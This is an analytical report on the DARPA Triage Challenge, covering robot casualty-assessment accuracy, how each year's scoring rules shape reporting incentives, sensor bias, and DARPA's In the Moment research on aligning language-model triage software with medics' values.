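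The chance that someone with a head wound has closed eyes, for instance, was set at 0.7. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 30% of casualties have a head wound and that 20% of those without one have their eyes closed. If a camera sees closed eyes, the chance of a head wound rises to

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.60

and if it sees open eyes, the chance falls to 0.14. The network can therefore say something about a casualty's head even when no detector has examined it. If it has no information about the eyes either, it still has the starting figure of 30%, so its best answer is that there is no wound.

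The team tested the network on 20 casualties in two runs, with 11 on an open battlefield and nine in a convoy ambush. Each casualty had nine findings to report, for a total of 180.

| | Robots alone | Robots with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 55 of 180 (31%) | 171 of 180 (95%) |
| Correct findings | 25 of 180 (14%) | 96 of 180 (53%) |
| Correct share of those reported | 46% | 56% |

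The network could not reach 100% coverage because the robots never found one of the casualties. The 53% that Rusiecki and colleagues call "overall triage accuracy" measures accuracy on separate findings, such as an arm wound or normal speech, not the share of casualties whom the system put in the right triage category.

Most of the improvement came from filling in findings that the detectors left blank. The network treats the detectors' reports as fact, so the 71 additional correct findings presumably all came from the 116 it filled in. That would make 61% of the filled-in findings correct, a higher rate than for the detectors' own reports. Wrong findings also rose, from 30 to 75. Whether this helps a medic depends on how much harm a wrong finding does compared with a blank.

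### Comparison with random guessing

Rusiecki and colleagues compared their system with a program that picks at random from the permitted answers. Each finding has two, three or four possible answers, so this program would get about 39% right on average. The table shows how many of the 20 casualties each method would get right.

| Finding | Robots alone | With the network | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
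| Severe bleeding | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Trouble breathing | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Head wound | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Torso wound | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| Leg injury | 8 | 11 | 6.7 |
| Arm injury | 3 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Eyes | 0 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Movement | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Speech | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Total, out of 180 | 25 | 96 | 70 |

The robots alone did far worse than guessing because they left most findings blank. With the network, they beat guessing on every finding, though often narrowly. For severe bleeding, someone tossing a coin for each casualty would do at least as well about one time in four. The published counts also don't separate missed bleeding, which leads to undertriage, from false alarms.

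Random guessing is also a weak baseline. If 14 of the 20 casualties had no head wound, a program that always answered "normal" would get 14 right without using any data about them, compared with the network's 15. The detectors produced no reports on heads, so the network may have been doing something similar. Comparing it with a program that always gives the most common answer would show whether it was.

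The equipment worked in both runs. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* that the team left out its third run, a plane crash, because hardware had failed beforehand. In the official results, Chiron scored 28 points in that run and DART scored 106. Those results also give Chiron slightly more points in the other two runs than the team's papers do, with no explanation in either source.

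The network would be safer to use if the medic's screen distinguished what a sensor had measured from what the software had inferred. A medic who reads "no torso wound" may not lift the casualty's shirt to check. A false detection could also lead the network to other wrong inferences. For example, a shadow mistaken for a severed leg would make severe bleeding look almost certain. The team reports no such case in its two runs but recommends testing for it.

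### The 2025 event

The second event had two courses, a crashed C-130 transport plane and an ambush at night. DARPA (2025) describes smoke, darkness and obstructions on the courses. Teams earned points for locating people and reporting their condition correctly, with bonuses for speed and deductions for some kinds of error.

| Team | Night ambush | Plane crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 192 | 536 | 728 |
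| RoboScout | 247 | 383 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 279 | 267 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 162 | 321 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 278 | 109 | 387 |
| Chiron | 181 | 176 | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 110 | 33 | 143 |
| Robotika | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DART won by a wide margin because of its score on the plane crash course. At night it came fourth, behind Coordinated Robotics, RoboScout and UAS-DTU, a team from Delhi Technological University that had scored only 109 points on the crash course. With one run per course, luck and breakdowns could account for some of these differences. Still, an agency choosing a system for night work would learn more from the scores for each course than from the total.

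The points can't be compared with those from 2024, when the scoring was different and the courses had fewer casualties. The points also don't show what share of findings were correct, because a team could have earned the same total by assessing a few casualties well or many poorly.

RoboScout, the University of Maryland's team, received an award for finding the most casualties. Its system combines custom-built drones with three Spot robots, four-legged machines made by Boston Dynamics. In a separate exercise, RoboScout and DART were among four teams that tried their robots alongside US Army medics. According to the university's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again*, the medics followed the casualties on a mobile phone display, and the robot dogs could call out to the casualties and pick up their replies. In its own announcement, Battelle says DART earned "high praise" from the medics, but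 it gives no measure of how much the robots helped.

### The 2026 final

According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, the final began with four separate tests of the robots' ability to find casualties, quickly pick out the severely injured, assess wounds and alertness in detail, and measure pulse and breathing. The best teams then went on to a course where medics worked with the robots. The robots were due to start alone, and the medics were due to enter five minutes later, when they could use the robots' reports to decide where to go.

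*DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the final scenario, in which a tornado had just hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some sat slumped in cars, and others lay on the ground or walked around asking for help. RoboScout won the grand prize of $1.5 million and DART came second.

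DARPA awarded that prize for the most simulated lives saved on the course with medics. A medic saved a life by reaching a severely injured casualty before that person's scripted death. DART had won three of the four separate tests (finding people, rapid triage and wound assessment), while RoboScout had won only the test for pulse and breathing. So the robots that did best on their own were not the ones that helped medics most, although DARPA's list of winners doesn't include scores and the gap may have been small.

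There are several possible explanations. RoboScout's team held its own mass casualty exercises with the university's medical school, and it may have been better at giving medics information they could use. Its ground robots may have been more useful inside buildings than drones. With different medics, another team might have won. To find out which of these mattered, the organisers would have to run the same course several times and swap the medics between teams.

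### What actors and manikins can show

The big advantage of staged casualties over real ones is that the organisers know the right answer. They can count how many people a robot missed, check whether it detected a leg wound, and measure how far its estimate of someone's breathing was from the chest strap's reading. They can also repeat a scene in the dark or fill it with smoke.

Make-up changes only how a volunteer looks. An actor with a fake stomach wound still has the pulse, skin temperature and blood pressure of a healthy person, so the robot never has to recognise the racing heart and pale skin of someone who is bleeding internally. Volunteers can't safely imitate shock, though they can imitate fast or irregular breathing. The pulse network that kept estimating 72 to 78 beats per minute shows how a flawed instrument can pass a test on healthy volunteers.

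Manikins can simulate injuries that volunteers can't, but most have no pulse or warm breath. The Pennsylvania team therefore added software that identifies manikins and sets their expected heart rate to zero. This software would have to be removed for a real disaster, because it could mistake a grey, motionless person without a detectable pulse for a manikin. Models trained on stage blood and rubber wounds may also have learned to recognise features of these props that real injuries lack.

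A British project shows that a high accuracy figure can mean little when the injuries are acted. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) combine drone video with readings from a chest-worn sensor to help medics on a battlefield. They filmed healthy young cadets who pretended to have an arm or head injury, limped, collapsed, crawled or ran. The best versions of the system identified the right action 85.7% of the time, compared with 71.4% for video alone.

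Those percentages are six sevenths and five sevenths, and nearly all the others in the paper are also whole numbers of sevenths. This suggests a very small test set, perhaps only seven clips. If so, one clip could account for the entire improvement. The two best versions recognised limping, collapsing, running and crawling every time, but one always mistook an arm injury for a collapse and the other always mistook a head injury for an arm injury.

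The cadets' vital signs were normal, so the researchers used a generative model to alter them. They trained it on hospital records and matched each acted injury to a diagnosis, such as bleeding for an arm injury and cardiac arrest for a collapse. The system has therefore never processed a real casualty's heartbeat together with a video of the same person. It also works only if people are already wearing the sensor, which is realistic for soldiers but not for the residents of a collapsed apartment block.

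The competition courses also left out some of what makes real disasters difficult. In 2025, DARPA excluded extreme temperatures, fire, tremors and hazardous materials. Runs lasted under 30 minutes, teams could change batteries, and buried casualties lay under only a shallow layer of rubble. Robots at the World Trade Center had to go much deeper, into rubble too hot for thermal cameras.

### Skin tone, age and clothing

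A robot that is accurate on average could still assess some people less accurately than others, and the way the sensors work gives reason to expect this. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light that carries the pulse signal, so the colour change is likely to be fainter in darker skin. The Pennsylvania team's software also identifies skin by its colour, so it will miss people whose skin colour falls outside its set range, especially in poor light.

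Age affects the results because babies normally breathe faster than adults. A filter that stops at 30 breaths a minute could miss a healthy baby's breathing, and software that applied adult limits would rate the baby as an emergency. A child's chest is also a smaller target for radar. Thick clothing hides wounds and skin, and a mask or scarf blocks the thermal camera's view of the nostrils.

DARPA also ran a separate competition entirely in simulation, which it ended after 2024. For this, DARPA created virtual casualties of different ages, sexes, body types and skin tones, and looked at how the pulse signal appeared on different skin tones. Simulated skin can reproduce only the differences its designers thought to include, so it can't replace tests on a varied group of people.

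The Pennsylvania, Chiron and ATRACT teams report their results by injury or action, so they don't show whether accuracy differed between groups of people. Chiron could hardly have measured such a difference with only 20 casualties. If four of them had dark skin, one extra mistake would lower that group's accuracy on a finding by 25 percentage points. Such differences would be easier to measure at the larger events, where the organisers already have each volunteer's true pulse and breathing and would only need to record skin tone, age and clothing as well.

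### Comparison with human medics

Medics also make mistakes, and Bhalla and colleagues' test on hospital records showed that START and SALT don't prevent them. Pamplin describes current triage as highly subjective, with low to moderate power to predict who needs treatment. But he was arguing for the competition, and his presentation includes no error rates for medics to compare with the robots'.

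In a fair comparison, medics and robots would assess the same casualties and be scored the same way. Chiron's 53% can't be compared with a figure from hospital records, because Chiron was scored on individual findings on actors, while the hospital figure is based on triage decisions about real injuries. The scores in the final measured how medics and robots did together. To show how much the robots added, DARPA would also need scores from medics who worked the same course without them.

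Better sensors would not remove all the errors, because pulse and breathing reveal only part of what is wrong. In a separate branch of the competition, teams used the first few minutes of recordings from thousands of real trauma cases to predict who would need treatments such as a blood transfusion. The organisers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for people who needed the treatment and people who didn't, so random guessing scores 50%.

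Nine teams took part in 2025. For five of the six kinds of treatment, no team passed 80% when it had only vital signs, recorded by medical equipment attached to the person. When the teams also had details of the injury, laboratory results and a record of earlier treatment, at least one team passed 80% for all six. A robot can't run laboratory tests in the rubble, but a medic can tell it what a hands-on examination has found.

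## How does the scoring rule change what a triage robot does?

Teams in the DARPA Triage Challenge prepare their robots to score points, so the scoring rule is in effect their written goal. DARPA has used a different rule each year. For any uncertain finding, a team can compare the average points for each possible answer with the points for leaving the answer blank. This comparison gives the best strategy for a team that cares only about its score, but it doesn't show whether any team followed that strategy.

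### 2024: mistakes cost nothing

Under DARPA's (2024) rules for the first event, a correct answer about severe bleeding earned 2 points, or 4 if it arrived in the first half of the run. A wrong or blank answer earned nothing. Answers about trouble breathing were scored the same way. The four findings about wounds earned points as a group (2 if all were right, 1 if at least two were), and so did the three about alertness.

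A team should therefore always have answered, however little its robot had seen. Each casualty had a coded tag nearby, and a robot that had read the tag could submit guesses without examining the person. On these nine findings, a program that guessed at random in the first half of the run would average 4.8 of a possible 12 points per casualty.

That is close to what a real system scored. In Team Chiron's run with 11 casualties, random answers would have averaged about 53 points. Rusiecki and colleagues report that the robots' detectors scored 25, and that adding a Bayesian network to fill in missing findings raised the score to 61. In the run with nine casualties, random answers would have averaged 43 points, while the detectors scored 16 alone and 45 with the network. The guessing program would still have needed a robot that reached every casualty in time, which few teams had.

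DARPA tried "to discourage guessing" by capping the number of reports on each finding at five more than the number of casualties, but this still allowed one guess per casualty on each finding.

The rule also discouraged some corrections. Only the last report on a finding counted, so a team that changed an early answer in the second half lost the early bonus. Suppose a robot reports early on that a man isn't bleeding severely, and later pictures make it 60% likely that he is. Leaving the report unchanged earns an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points, while correcting it earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Correcting it raises the team's expected score only if severe bleeding is more than two-thirds likely.

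### 2025: points off for mistakes

In the second year, DARPA subtracted points for most wrong answers. A blank still scored zero. If a correct answer earns *g* points and a wrong one costs *l*, an answer with probability *p* of being right is worth giving when

p · g > (1 − p) · l, which means p > l / (g + l)

| Finding | Possible answers | Right | Wrong | Worth answering if the chance of being right is above |
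|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding, trouble breathing | 2 | +4 | −2 | 1/3 |
| Pulse, breathing rate | A number | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wounds (four body regions) | 3 or 4 | +1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Eyes, speech, movement | 3 or 4 | +2 | −2 | 1/2 |

A robot could still expect to gain points by guessing about severe bleeding. There were only two possible answers, so the more likely one would be right at least half the time and gain an average of at least 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. Speech had four possible answers: normal, abnormal, absent and not testable. If the most likely one has a 40% chance of being right, giving it loses an average of 0.4 points, so the robot should leave the field blank.

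Wrong guesses at pulse and breathing rate still carried no penalty, so a faulty instrument, such as the University of Pennsylvania's pulse network that gave nearly everybody a normal reading, would not have lost its team any points. A made-up pulse could even help. A team earned 5 points for locating a casualty only if it also filled in at least three medical findings. A robot that had located someone but had no other information could meet this condition with an invented pulse, an invented breathing rate and a guess about bleeding.

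Corrections were worth even less than in 2024. DARPA ignored any second answer to a finding in the first assessment. Teams could send a later update, but it earned points only for findings that they had reported correctly the first time and that had changed since. A robot that missed a bleed and detected it later would earn no points for reporting it in an update.

A team could get around this by reporting the person again as a new casualty. If two reports under different identity numbers matched the same person, DARPA counted whichever scored higher, so the second report could correct a mistake in the first. Doing this used up one of a limited number of reports and ruled out a 10-point bonus for accounting for everyone without false or duplicate reports. A team with no hope of that bonus had little to lose, but the same person would appear twice on a medic's screen.

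### Chiron's findings under other rules

Chiron's published results from 2024 show how much the penalty matters. Chiron got 25 findings right and 30 wrong with its detectors alone, and 96 right and 75 wrong with the network added.

| Penalty for a mistake (a correct finding earns 1) | Detectors alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 96 |
| 1 | −5 | +21 |
| 2 | −35 | −54 |

With equal rewards and penalties, the detectors score worse than a robot that reports nothing, and the network scores better than one. If the penalty for a mistake is more than about 1.28 times the reward for a correct finding, the network's total falls below zero, so reporting nothing would score better. Above about 1.58 times, the network scores worse than the detectors alone. The organisers' choice of penalty can therefore make the same software look like a large improvement or a change for the worse.

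The 2025 rule gives different points to different findings. Applied to Chiron's 2024 findings, and leaving out location, pulse, bonuses and the rule that no casualty's total could fall below zero, it produces these scores:

| Finding | Right, with the network | Wrong, with the network | Points with the network | Points for detectors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble breathing | 16 | 3 | +58 | +18 |
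| Severe bleeding | 12 | 7 | +34 | +12 |
| Head wound | 15 | 4 | +11 | 0 |
| Torso wound | 11 | 8 | +3 | 0 |
| Leg injury | 11 | 8 | +3 | +2 |
| Arm injury | 8 | 11 | −3 | −8 |
| Eyes | 8 | 11 | −6 | −2 |
| Movement | 8 | 11 | −6 | 0 |
| Speech | 7 | 12 | −10 | −4 |
| Total | 96 | 75 | +84 | +18 |

The network is still well ahead, but it would have scored 109 instead of 84 if it had left arms, eyes, movement and speech blank for every casualty. A team could know this only after seeing the correct answers, although it could estimate its error rates from practice runs. Chiron had no reason to leave these fields blank in 2024, when a correct answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing.

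Most of the 84 points come from correct answers about trouble breathing and severe bleeding, for which DARPA awarded four points each. Tossing a coin to answer the bleeding question for each casualty would have averaged 19 points.

### When one mistake is worse than another

Under the 2025 rule, a robot lost 2 points for a wrong answer about bleeding, whether it missed a severe bleed or reported one that wasn't there. In a real disaster, missing a severe bleed can kill someone, while a false report may delay a medic by half a minute.

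Suppose a robot estimates a 30% chance that a woman is bleeding severely. Reporting "absent" earns an average of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2 points, while reporting "present" loses an average of 0.2. To maximise its score, the robot should therefore report "absent" for any casualty with less than a 50% chance of severe bleeding. Among 100 people like her, it would report "absent" for all of them and miss the 30 who were bleeding severely.

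Now suppose that overlooking a bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Reporting "absent" has an expected cost of 10p, and reporting "present" has an expected cost of 1 − p. The robot should report "present" when

10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11

The threshold is about 9%. At 30%, the expected penalty is 3 for "absent" and 0.7 for "present", so the robot should flag the woman.

DARPA's bonus for early reports moved the threshold a little in this direction. In 2025, the bonus added 2 points for a correct early answer about bleeding, but only for casualties who needed immediate treatment. If everyone with severe bleeding qualified and nobody else did, a robot reporting early should have answered "present" when the probability of severe bleeding was at least 3/7, or 43%, which is still far above 9%.

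A low threshold also produces many false alarms. Of the people flagged at exactly 1 in 11, ten of every eleven are not bleeding. A single medic with 40 flagged casualties might arrive too late to help the ones who are, so false alarms do more harm when medics are scarce. The factor of ten is only an example, and the right number could change during a single response.

The robot could avoid fixing the threshold in advance by reporting the probability itself. A medic with time to spare could then look at everybody above 5%, and a busy one could start with those above 50%. The scoring rule would have to reward honest probabilities. One that does is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the reported probability *q* and what turns out to be true (1 for bleeding, 0 for none). The average penalty is

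p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p, so a team loses points on average by reporting anything other than its real estimate. This rule doesn't stop a team from having bad estimates, but it removes the reason to shade them.

### Four tests in the 2026 final

DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) scored each of the robots' four separate tests out of 100. For finding people, the formula was

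score = 100 × Σ(Lᵢ − 0.5 · Kᵢ) / (C · T)

The sum runs over every five-second interval in a 15-minute test. Lᵢ is the number of casualties found so far, Kᵢ is the number of false reports so far, C is the number of casualties and T is the number of intervals. Reports were final, so a correct one earned credit from the moment it arrived until the end of the test, and a false one lost half as much over the same period, though the score couldn't go below zero.

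A drone that couldn't look again should have reported anything at least one-third likely to be a casualty. One that could look again would often have earned more credit by doing so before reporting. Suppose a drone sees a shape three minutes into the test that might be a person under a tarpaulin, and it would need two minutes to fly closer and make certain. If the shape is 60% likely to be a person, reporting now earns an average of (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4) × 12 = 4.8 minutes of credit, while checking first earns 0.6 × 10 = 6. At 90%, reporting now earns 10.2 and checking first earns 9. The two options earn the same at 75%, or at a lower probability if the drone could use the two minutes to find somebody else.

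Penalizing false reports is a sensible way to reward careful searching, but setting the penalty at half the score for a casualty is arbitrary. A false report can lead a crew to start digging at a collapsed building, whereas it wastes little on the competition course.

In the test of rapid triage, the robot had to put each casualty into one of five categories: urgent because of bleeding, urgent because of breathing, non-urgent and able to walk, non-urgent and unable to walk, or dead. A wrong category again lost half as many points as a right one earned. The penalty for marking a living, bleeding person as dead was the same as for being wrong about whether a lightly injured person could walk.

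The other two tests rewarded accuracy but not speed. For vital signs, alertness and evacuation priority, the score was

right / (right + wrong + missing)

A missing answer and a wrong one lowered the score by the same amount, so teams should have guessed every time, as in 2024. A year earlier, DARPA had given teams a reason not to answer for alertness, and this rule removed it.

DARPA used a similar formula for injuries, but it has the odd effect that teams with worse detectors gain more from doubtful reports. Suppose a team has 10 correct injury reports, 5 false ones and 5 missed injuries, for a score of 50%. If it reports one more possible injury and is right, one of the misses becomes a correct report and the score rises to 55%. If it is wrong, the score falls to 47.6%. It should therefore report any injury that is more than about 32% likely. For a team with only 4 correct reports and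 the same total of 20, the threshold is about 16%.

### Medics and robots together

The runs with medics decided the grand prize. DARPA said these runs were meant to increase the number of lives that medics save, but it combined five measures into a score out of 100.

| Points | Measure |
|---|---|
| 20 | Share of severely injured casualties whom a medic reaches in time to treat |
| 25 | How quickly and accurately the robots locate casualties |
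| 25 | How quickly and accurately the robots give each casualty a first triage category |
| 15 | Whether each casualty has the right evacuation priority near the end |
| 15 | Whether the team picks the right people for the first evacuation vehicles |

If ten casualties are severely injured, treating one of them in time earns 20 / 10 = 2 points on the first measure. If a team's medics treat three more of them in time than a rival's medics do, the team gains a 6-point lead. The rival can make up the difference by raising its location score from 50% to 74%, even if the additional location reports don't help a medic reach anybody. A team could therefore win the grand prize without saving the most simulated lives.

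Counting the robots' reports so heavily is defensible. The number of people treated depends on how fast the medics run and which way they turn, and with only ten severe casualties, luck could easily decide the result. Location and triage scores use more casualties and measure the robots more directly, which makes them useful for comparing robots. But a fire brigade choosing a system would want the number of people treated reported separately.

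DARPA's evacuation points also depended on who left first. A team earned them by filling the first vehicles, which had between 4 and 12 seats, with casualties who were alive but didn't speak or move. The Sacco method would often send someone less badly hurt whose chance of survival was falling faster. DARPA's rule comes closer to treating the worst off first, so a team that maximised expected lives saved could lose points.

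### The bonus for autonomy

On top of the 100 points, a team received 15 more if its robots operated without human control for at least 60% of the run. DARPA measured human control by timing how long any operator spent inside a marked zone around the controls, with a minimum of one second per visit. Steering one robot for a minute therefore counted the same as steering all ten for a minute.

In a 25-minute run, a team could steer for ten minutes without penalty. Going over that limit lost the team all 15 points at once, and steering after that brought no further penalty. Suppose an operator has used up the ten minutes and sees a robot stuck in a doorway, a few metres from a woman who is bleeding heavily. Freeing the robot would allow a medic to find her in time. Her treatment would earn 2 points but the intervention would lose 15, so the operator would have to save eight people to gain points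 overall.

Saving her could also raise the other scores, but with 50 casualties and four evacuation seats, one person could add at most about 7 points across all five measures. That is less than half of the bonus, so a team that cared only about points would leave the robot in the doorway.

DARPA had good reasons to reward autonomy. It wanted systems that work mostly "without the need for substantive human interventions", and its rules required a separate operator for each robot under manual control. A crew of six with ten robots would have to leave some idle if it steered them all manually. At a real disaster, the shortage of operators would probably be worse, and concrete can cut the radio link between operator and robot. Without some reward for autonomy, the prize might have gone to the team with the best pilots, and DARPA would have learned little about that team's software.

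The 60% threshold also leaves room for help when a robot gets into trouble, but the sudden loss of 15 points just beyond the limit is a problem. DARPA could instead have made the bonus proportional to the share of the run without steering. Each minute of steering would then reduce the bonus by 0.6 points in a 25-minute run. An operator could spend three minutes freeing the robot, lose 1.8 points, and still gain from the woman's treatment. DARPA could also have excluded steering that a medic asks for.

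The final also barred team members from confirming or rejecting a triage category that their software proposed, even if they could see from the video that it was wrong. The bonus didn't cover this kind of help. The ban keeps people's corrections out of the software's test results, but it would be a bad rule for a rescue. DARPA did allow teams to build systems that accepted updates from the medics.

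### What the teams did

There is little evidence that teams followed these incentives. The clearest case is Chiron. Rusiecki and colleagues state that their main objective in 2024 was to maximise the total score, and their network produced answers to all nine questions about every casualty the robots found, which the 2024 rule rewarded. But they also had a medical reason to combine the detectors, since one injury can be a clue to another, so they might have built the same network under a different rule.

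DARPA's changes to the scoring are weaker evidence. It capped reports in 2024 because it expected some guessing. The penalties it added in 2025 may have been a response to heavy guessing, but they could equally have been meant to make the competition more realistic. eWeek's *Inside DARPA’s High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots* reports that teams in 2024 found that unclear scoring could derail good ideas, but it gives no example of a robot that behaved differently because of the scoring.

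DARPA's team scores for 2024 and 2025 are totals for each run, so they don't show which entries were guesses and which were measurements, how many fields a team left blank, or whether it sent duplicate reports to correct its mistakes. A record of each time operators took and left the controls in the final, along with what the robots' cameras were showing, would help show whether the autonomy bonus affected them. If operators often stopped steering just short of the limit while a robot was stuck, the bonus probably influenced them.

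The effect on reporting would be easier to test. A team could run the same recorded sensor data through its software several times, with the reporting thresholds set for a different year's rule each time, and count the severe bleeds the software missed in each run.

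## Who should set the ranking, and who answers for it?

Software that ranks casualties reflects somebody's priorities, even if nobody at the disaster site chose them. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, the organisers set them through the scoring rule. A rescue agency that buys a triage robot could take them from an official protocol, a particular medic's judgement, or the views of the public, any of whom might one day need rescue.

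### Protocol, medic or public

A protocol such as SALT has the strongest claim to set the ranking, because anyone can read it before an accident and an agency that dislikes the results can change it for everyone at once. But protocols leave some questions open, such as who counts as expectant under SALT and who goes first within START's red group.

Medics fill those gaps from experience. They also know things a protocol can't cover, for example that the second ambulance is stuck behind a fallen bridge. But experienced medics disagree, and few have time in a crisis to write down their reasons.

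The public should have a say in the ranking because their lives may depend on it. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe projects that learn priorities from people's choices. In some, researchers showed people pairs of allocations that differed in fairness and total benefit, then fitted a formula to their answers. The formula usually adds up weighted factors, but in interviews many people say they use cut-off rules instead. A majority may also want something that triage protocols rule out. Participants in Sundvall and colleagues' lifeguard experiments gave a lot of weight to who was drunk, and a robot that copied their priorities might pass over a badly hurt driver because he caused the crash.

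Rescuers also have a stake in the ranking. *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue* (Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues, 2017) reports on workshops in which rescue workers discussed the values that robots affect and where those values conflict. For example, a robot can spare a rescuer from entering a dangerous building, but a trapped and injured person may be terrified when a machine arrives with no human nearby. Robots also collect more information, which can include pictures of casualties and data on rescuers' stress levels. The workshops can help identify problems that people writing a protocol might overlook, but they don't replace asking the public, because the participants were rescue workers.

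A protocol probably has to set the outer limits, because an agency needs a rule it can publish and defend. Experts disagree on some of the choices within those limits, and DARPA has spent several years testing whether software could make those choices the way a chosen person would.

### In the Moment

DARPA's programme In the Moment studies whether people hand over difficult decisions more readily to software that decides as they would. DARPA (2022) planned to spend two years on triage in small military units and 18 months on mass casualty events. DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work to understand how humans can develop* (2023) announced the research teams. The second phase began in April 2025 and also covered cybersecurity, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, a company that builds the decision software.

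In the long term, the programme aims to go beyond advice. DARPA's goal, quoted by Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, is software that can take on "human-off-the-loop" responsibilities, meaning that it decides with no person supervising. The military wants this because of a shortage of medics. Umlauf, Remley and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*, expect a war between major powers to disrupt evacuation and produce casualty rates not seen since the Second World War.

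To match software to a person, researchers first have to describe how that person decides. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) does this with six attributes drawn from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 short triage scenarios to test these attributes.

| Attribute | What a person who scores high tends to do | Scenarios |
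|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rule even when it seems to waste time | 3 |
| Fairness | Treat people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefer the option with the narrower range of outcomes | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stay with the current casualty instead of switching to a new one | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour people who behaved well or weren't to blame | 12 |
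| Utilitarianism | Save the most people, even if some get no treatment | 21 |

The programme's later experiments measured four attributes: merit focus, which is close to moral desert; affiliation focus, which is the tendency to favour casualties from one's own military unit; how far medics put their own safety first; and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have.

The last of these is directly useful for a rescue robot, which may have to choose between a person it has found and others it hasn't. The safety attribute transfers badly, because a robot that copied a cautious medic would avoid the dangerous places it was built to enter.

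### Steering a language model

Hu and colleagues steered their language models with written instructions. They gave each model a scenario with several possible answers and asked it to explain its reasoning and pick one. To steer the models toward high fairness, they added a definition of fairness and a description of how a very fair person behaves.

Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they also asked repeatedly. They ran each scenario five times with the instruction they wanted and five times with its opposite, counting answers from the first set as votes for an option and answers from the second as votes against it. Suppose a thief is more badly hurt than the bystander who tried to stop him, and the target is high moral desert. These invented votes show how the method works:

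| | Thief first | Bystander first |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction for high moral desert | 3 | 2 |
| Instruction for low moral desert | 5 | 0 |
| Votes for, minus votes against | −2 | +2 |

A simple majority of the model's answers under the first instruction would choose the thief. Subtracting the model's own leaning towards the more serious injury changes the choice to the bystander. The method is designed to make this correction, but it can also select an option that most of the model's direct answers rejected.

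Before alignment, the best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, chose the option that fitted the target about half the time. The instructions alone raised this to 80% for high targets and 76% for low ones, and adding the voting raised it to 83% and 86%. Another model, Falcon, stayed near 50%. These are small models from 2023, so the exact scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The test was also easier than real triage, because the scenario writers intended the link between each answer and its attribute to be obvious to a human reader.

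*ALIGN* (2025) shows this effect in a real model, using a similar case. The unaligned software treated the thief first because of his injuries. When set to high moral desert, it first treated the person who had tried to stop him, citing their greater "moral merit".

Kitware later changed the method so that the language model no longer picks the answer. The model scores each option on every attribute, and a separate calculation chooses the option closest to the target. Suppose a medic scores 0.2 on merit focus and 0.9 on searching for more casualties. Staying with the current casualty scores 0.2 and 0.1, while leaving to search scores 0.5 and 0.8. The straight-line distances from the medic are

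stay: √(0² + 0.8²) = 0.80

search: √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.32

so the software leaves to search. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the paper that sets out this approach, treats the ability to trade one value off against another as something researchers should test directly. The arithmetic is easy to check, which is a real advantage over a written explanation. But it can only consider what is on the list of attributes. If the urgency of the injury isn't there, it has no effect on the distance.

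The programme's measure of success also has a weakness, because it compares averages rather than individual decisions. Kitware (2025) calculates alignment as one minus the gap between the average score of the software's choices and the target, and reports a 31% improvement over unaligned software. Suppose a medic favours the innocent party in five dilemmas out of ten, for an average of 0.5, and the software favours the innocent party only in the other five. The software gets a perfect score although it disagrees with the medic every time. Counting matching decisions case by case would reveal this.

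### Do people hand over decisions?

The main results come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues presented at the 2026 MHSRS, a US military health research conference. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and analysed results for 64. Each participant first answered triage questions that measured the four attributes. They then saw decisions from software that matched them closely, software that matched them poorly, and unaligned software, and rated how much they trusted each.

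Participants trusted software more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.22 when the software matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The rest may have come from participants' general attitudes to AI or the details of the case.

The result for delegation looks much stronger. When participants had to choose between aligned and unaligned software, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. That matches the programme's goal for its second phase, which Kitware gives as 85%, up from 60%. But the forced choice doesn't show how many medics would give up the decision at all, because even those who would rather decide personally had to pick one of the two.

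McVay and colleagues also put participants in a virtual-reality disaster and found that the attribute scores predicted the order in which participants treated and evacuated casualties. This matters because a questionnaire is useless for setting a robot's priorities if people behave differently under pressure. The team's slides don't show how large these effects were.

A pilot study by Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern among 263 civilians with no triage training. Participants made a choice in a scenario, then saw software make the same or the opposite choice in a similar one. They were more likely to give a higher trust rating when the choices matched (odds ratio 1.87), but the correlation was only 0.15 in the larger of two samples and 0.22 in the smaller. Smith and colleagues also suggest that explanations help most when people already agree with the software, but neither of the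 combined effects they tested was statistically distinguishable from chance.

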